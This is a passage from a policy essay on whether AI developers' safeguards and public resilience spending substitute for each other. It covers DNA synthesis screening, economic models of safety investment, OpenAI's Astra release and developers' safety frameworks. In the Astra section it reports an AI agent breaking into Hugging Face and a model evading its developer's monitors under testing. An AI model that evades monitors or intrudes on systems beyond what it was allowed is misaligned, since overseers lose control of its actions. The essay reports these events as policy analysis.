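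SynthID Bio, an experimental project at Google DeepMind, connects a safeguard to screening more directly. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a way to mark AI-designed proteins without making them work less well. A DNA supplier that could read the mark would know more about an order than its sequence alone reveals. The mark would then complement screening in the economist's strict sense, because marking by the AI developer would make the supplier's check more valuable. However, a missing mark would not prove that an order was safe, since some developers will not mark their tools' designs.

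Screening will need further changes. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects that list-based screening will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time. It recommends a standard screening system that uses AI. Mehta and Hopkins want NIST to judge screening software by what it can detect, so that the standard doesn't go out of date whenever someone invents a new sequence.

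### Biological risk as an AI problem

If officials see biological attack mainly as something that AI might enable, they may turn first to model evaluations, filters and restricted releases, and overlook measures that would help against any outbreak. This is a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nonproliferation draws attention away from better defences.

The history of screening is mostly evidence against this worry. Biden's AI order and Trump's AI Action Plan both cover screening alongside tests of AI models. AI companies have also promoted screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a June appeal to Congress for mandatory screening and record-keeping, backed by the heads of major AI companies, AI sceptics and life scientists. The same month, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic proposed a policy framework for governments with one part on the duties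 of AI developers and another on societal resilience.

The worry is more convincing when it concerns the choice between resilience measures. Screening is easier to connect to AI than spare hospital beds are, because DNA synthesis is the point at which a design on a computer becomes a physical object. Gronvall supports screening but calls it only one tool among many, and wants more resources for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparation for pandemics, whether natural or deliberate. If officials choose biological defences for their connection to AI, they could advance screening without improving these broader measures.

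A similar bias could affect spending on screening itself. The discovery that AI-designed proteins can get past screening software is new and alarming, while small suppliers that don't screen at all are an old problem. Funders who want to reduce the risk from AI could spend too much on better detection and too little on getting more suppliers to screen, even though a supplier that doesn't screen will miss the most familiar pathogens as easily as AI-designed ones.

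### Why the rules took so long

Most of the delay came before safeguards on AI models could have caused it. Between 2010 and 2020, the American government had voluntary guidelines, a proposal for something stronger and a review that it let lapse. Almost nobody was then testing chatbots for dangerous knowledge of biology. Suppliers also had a commercial reason to hold back on screening, because those that pay experts to review orders compete with others that don't. The preamble to the November policy acknowledges this problem.

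The later delay has several likely causes. Mehta and Hopkins point to the change of administration, cuts to staff and budgets at the Department of Health and Human Services, and an unusually unproductive Congress. The same May 2025 order also gave the White House science office the large task of writing new rules on high-risk biological research, which it finished in July 2026, four months before the screening policy. If the two tasks competed for the same officials, other biosecurity work contributed to the delay.

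AI work could still slow screening in future. NIST must verify screening systems, write the standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, but NTI notes that the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, is also part of NIST, and under the AI Action Plan it would lead evaluations of biological risk. Screening and these evaluations both need people who understand biology and computing. If NIST misses its screening deadlines while CAISI recruits from the same small group, that would be stronger evidence of crowding out than any so far.

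### How typical screening is

DNA synthesis screening is a counterexample to the claim that attention to AI models always comes at the expense of resilience. It cannot show that safeguards usually help resilience, partly because support for screening seems to have come mostly from alarm about AI. Governments and companies might have supported screening just as much if they had been equally worried about AI but had built no filters and restricted no models.

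Screening is also unusually easy to adopt. The executive branch could attach conditions to research grants without a new law from Congress. The number of suppliers is manageable, many large ones want common rules, and buyers and suppliers bear much of the cost. In these respects screening is more like a rule for AI companies than like preparing thousands of hospitals for an outbreak. Disease surveillance and hospital readiness would be harder tests, because they need large amounts of public money every year and no small group of companies can carry them out.

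## Whether resilience spending lets AI developers do less

When governments and DNA suppliers do more to prevent biological attacks, AI developers may see less reason to do their own part, in which case resilience would crowd out safeguards. Suppose a filter costs a developer $8 million a year and stops 100 attacks on hospitals, each of which would do $1 million of damage. The developer bears 10% of any damage through lawsuits and lost customers, so the filter saves it $10 million and is worth having. If better-prepared hospitals halve the damage from each attack, the filter saves the developer only $5 million, and the developer drops it. The single planner in the earlier examples would have kept the filter, because a planner counts everyone's losses and the filter would still prevent $50 million of damage.

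### A developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a similar temptation between two firms. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces any minimum safety standards, and the firms agree how to share revenue. The developer then brings the model to a safety level *x*, and the specialist raises it to *y*. Revenue is *r* times *y*, so a safer product earns more. The profits are

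developer: δ*ry* − *c*₀*x*²

specialist: (1 − δ)*ry* − *c*₁(*y* − *x*)²

Here δ is the developer's share of revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how costly safety work is for each firm. Costs rise with the square of the safety level, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

Without regulation, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done. If the developer does less, the final product is less safe and both firms earn less, so the developer has a reason to make an effort. A minimum standard for the specialist can remove that reason, because the specialist has to make up whatever the developer leaves out if the product would otherwise fall short of the standard.

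The table shows what happens when *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Laufer and colleagues use the floor of 0.49 and the pair of floors in the last row as examples, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

| Rule | Developer's effort | Specialist's addition | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
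| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a floor of 0.40 or 0.49, the developer stops all safety work and earns more than before, but the product ends up less safe than with no rule. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A floor above 0.5 cannot make the product less safe, because it is higher than the level the firms would have reached themselves, but the developer still leaves nearly all the work to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak floor will backfire however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

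Floors on both firms work much better, doubling safety and raising both firms' earnings. A voluntary agreement to do the same would not hold, because once the developer has reached 0.5, the specialist earns 0.31 if it adds 0.25 but only 0.25 if it adds the promised 0.5. The developer can foresee this and has no reason to go first. A rule that binds both firms makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

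They also simulate a game with three specialists in which firms invest in performance as well as safety. A minimum safety requirement for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe than they were with no regulation. Adding a minimum for the developer prevented this.

### Why a later model finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models the market in more detail. One provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to deal with customers. The provider and the firms can all collect data to train the model to make fewer harmful mistakes. If the provider collects *n* data points and a firm collects *k*, the firm's effective amount of safety data is

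*k* + (*n* + 1)^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task.

In this model, more effort by the provider lowers the firm's effort. Each firm has a target for its total safety data, beyond which another data point would cost more than it saved, and it collects only what the provider has not supplied. Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If *n* + 1 is 1,600, the provider's data is worth 40 and the firm collects 60. If the provider raises *n* + 1 to 3,600, its data is worth 60, the firm collects 40, and the product is no safer. The provider's work improves safety only when *n* + 1 exceeds 10,000, by which point the firm has stopped collecting data. Below that level, the crowding out is complete, but the combined effort never falls.

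A minimum standard for the firms does not make Tsoy's provider do less. A standard below the firms' target changes nothing, while one above it makes the firms do more and the provider do at least as much as before. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper to its simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining.

Two differences between Laufer's model and Tsoy's help explain this. A floor makes Laufer's specialist fill whatever gap the developer leaves, instead of adding a fixed amount. Tsoy's firms fill the gap even without a floor, so a floor gives the provider no new opportunity to exploit them. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it can charge more for a model that saves the firms trouble, whereas Laufer's firms divide the revenue before the developer starts.

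Subsidies are a closer parallel to public spending on resilience, and under Tsoy's formulas they do lead the provider to do less. Suppose the government pays half the cost of the firms' safety data in the example above. Saving the firms work is now worth half as much to the provider, so it cuts *n* + 1 from 1,600 to 400, and the value of its data falls from 40 to 20. But the firms now want more safety. If accidents fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, their target rises from 100 to about 141, so the product is safer even though the provider does less.

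Both papers are about the safety of products that firms build on a model, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so they apply to societal resilience only by analogy. A water utility attacked by someone using an AI model usually has no contract with the model's developer. It cannot offer a higher fee for better safeguards, so the bargaining that rewards Tsoy's provider is missing. No rule guarantees that the utility will reach a given level of safety either, so a developer that weakens its safeguards cannot count on the utility to fill the gap. The models therefore show how resilience spending could reduce a developer's effort, but not how often it does.

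### The cyberdefence pledge and the Astra release

A possible example is OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, the same day it announced its $1 billion cyberdefence pledge. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It is also harder to monitor than the previous model, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. A company might well announce a resilience programme alongside a risky release to make the release look responsible.

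OpenAI strengthened its own safeguards beforehand, which is evidence against a simple swap of safeguards for resilience spending. It paused some training for two weeks after its agent broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that the company later delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

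OpenAI justified the release by citing these safeguards, not the pledge, although it did call helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach". It strengthened them in the weeks before the pledge. Without a defence programme to announce, it might have strengthened them further or delayed the release longer, but only internal records of the release decision could show whether it would have.

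In the one report of a cut, the *Financial Times* said that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models in July (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team remains. Even if the newspaper is right, a reorganisation two months before the pledge is weak evidence that the pledge replaced anything.

OpenAI says it made the pledge because defenders have a short time to fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. It wants organisations to use the subsidised access within six months, which fits that explanation. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced the programme at a summit for 300 security leaders, which may also help explain the date. OpenAI has commercial motives too, since a utility that learns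 to use its tools may later pay for them, and The Straits Times notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI has made another argument that could do more to weaken safeguards. In August it wrote that models with advanced hacking abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. On this view, releasing a more capable model is a way to build resilience, and every month of delay hurts defenders. A company could use that argument to justify almost any release. But OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

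### Clauses that let developers relax safeguards

Developers' safety frameworks allow them to lower their standards, but the stated trigger is what rivals do, not how well society is prepared. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

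The clause has some logic, because a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI did not invoke it when explaining the Astra release, and said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

Greater resilience could also indirectly make it easier for OpenAI to meet the condition about overall risk. If hospitals and utilities were much better protected, a weaker filter would add less to the risk of severe harm. There is no public sign that OpenAI has reasoned this way.

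Anthropic has gone further in tying its promises to what others do. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor cites an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

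Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful developers stop while others continue, it argues, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore commits itself only to what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and sets out separately what it thinks the whole industry should do.

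Anthropic still accepts some limits. If the industry's models pose a high risk and Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, it must explain how its protections compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it also promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case that they are safe or no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its relevant rivals can already make such a case, it promises to wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

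In these conditions Anthropic has the same problem as the two firms in Laufer's game, which would both do more if each could be sure the other would too. OpenAI makes a similar case for shared rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. A binding standard for all leading developers would stop them from using their rivals as an excuse to do less.

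Anthropic's policy does address resilience for models that could help a well-funded team create new biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that developers of these models show that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security strong enough to make it hard for even well-resourced attackers to steal a model. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard. It promises instead to extend its existing protections to more uses, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early and responding to them.

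The advice on early detection could become a substitute for security, because advising governments costs a developer far less than protecting a model from a hostile state. The policy does not present the advice that way, and it gives competition as the reason for not promising more.

### Passing the responsibility to society

Some critics object to the idea of resilience itself, arguing that talk of it makes new technology seem inevitable and passes responsibility to the people who have to live with it. Simons, Saeri and colleagues, who describe this criticism in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), add that technology companies have used the word to promote charitable projects and to support positions against regulation. They do not describe a company that cited a particular resilience programme as its reason for opposing a particular rule, which would be much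 stronger evidence that resilience spending lets developers do less.

OpenAI's announcement of its pledge gives the charge some support. In it, OpenAI warned that attacks would become far more widespread as models around the world improved, and that this "puts every organization on notice". That includes small water utilities, which had no say in the matter. OpenAI wrote as if more capable models simply happen, although it released one that day. But the warning was largely correct. Two months later, anyone could download a Chinese model with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's June model, so a water utility would have faced the danger even if OpenAI had released nothing.

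Costs can shift onto society even when AI developers don't reduce their safeguards. A utility may have to pay for protection against a danger that AI companies helped to create, even if those companies work as hard on their filters as ever. This seems unfair, but cutting resilience spending would not make it fairer, because the utility would then suffer the attacks instead. Extending liability to developers, which Buterin finds reasonable, would address the unfairness more directly.

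Companies' policy positions are mixed evidence. The heads of major AI companies backed mandatory DNA synthesis screening, but that places little burden on them because the duties fall on others. Anthropic's proposals are more informative. Its June framework for governments covers developers' duties as well as societal resilience, and in its scaling policy it favours having third parties judge whether every leading developer's safety case is good enough. Such rules would bind Anthropic, although they would also restrain the rivals it worries about. Anthropic's positions, at least, do not fit the claim that companies support resilience to avoid regulation.

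### Assessing what companies contribute

Simons and colleagues propose a way to check what companies do for resilience. They adapt a method for assessing countries to companies that deploy AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. Sixteen indicators fall into three groups:

- **Vulnerability** covers how far the company exposes society to its agents, including how widely it deploys them and how much they may do without approval.
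- **Coping capacity** covers help when something goes wrong, such as ways to stop an agent, records of what it did and repair of the damage.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term protection, such as outside testing, public reports of incidents and tools that help other organisations defend themselves.

As a trial, the researchers searched 21 Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and matched 142 passages to the indicators. Microsoft did best where resilience suited its business, for example in selling security products and giving each agent an identity that customers can track. Coverage was weaker where a commitment might burden the company, such as limits it would not cross, a duty to shut down systems in an emergency, or compensation for people its agents harm.

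Risk thresholds had 25 matching passages, more than any other indicator, yet Microsoft does not rule out deploying a model that reaches its critical level of risk. Such a model gets further review and more protections. Counting the passages would have hidden this gap, which the researchers could see only by reading what the passages committed the company to.

One would expect this uneven pattern if companies chose the cheapest or most profitable forms of resilience, but it does not show that Microsoft weakened any safeguard in return. The assessment covers one company at one time and relies on what that company chose to publish. Simons and colleagues point out that the documents may omit measures that exist or describe measures that do not work.

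The indicators also mix safeguards, such as limits on what an agent may do, with resilience measures, such as defensive tools for other organisations. A company could therefore loosen its limits, give away more security software, and keep the same overall score. Researchers would see the change in the separate indicators if they repeated the assessment every year. Simons and colleagues suggest tracking companies over time and checking whether those that score well have fewer or less serious incidents.

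Even if safeguard scores clearly fell as resilience scores rose, the scores alone wouldn't show why, since a company might loosen its limits because a rival did so. Researchers would also need spending figures and the reasons behind release decisions. Anthropic's policy may provide some of those reasons, because it requires the company to publish regular reports explaining its protections, any important changes to them and why it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If Anthropic argued in one of these reports that better disease monitoring made a weaker filter acceptable, that would be direct evidence that resilience had displaced a safeguard, and outsiders could check whether the monitoring was good enough to justify the change.
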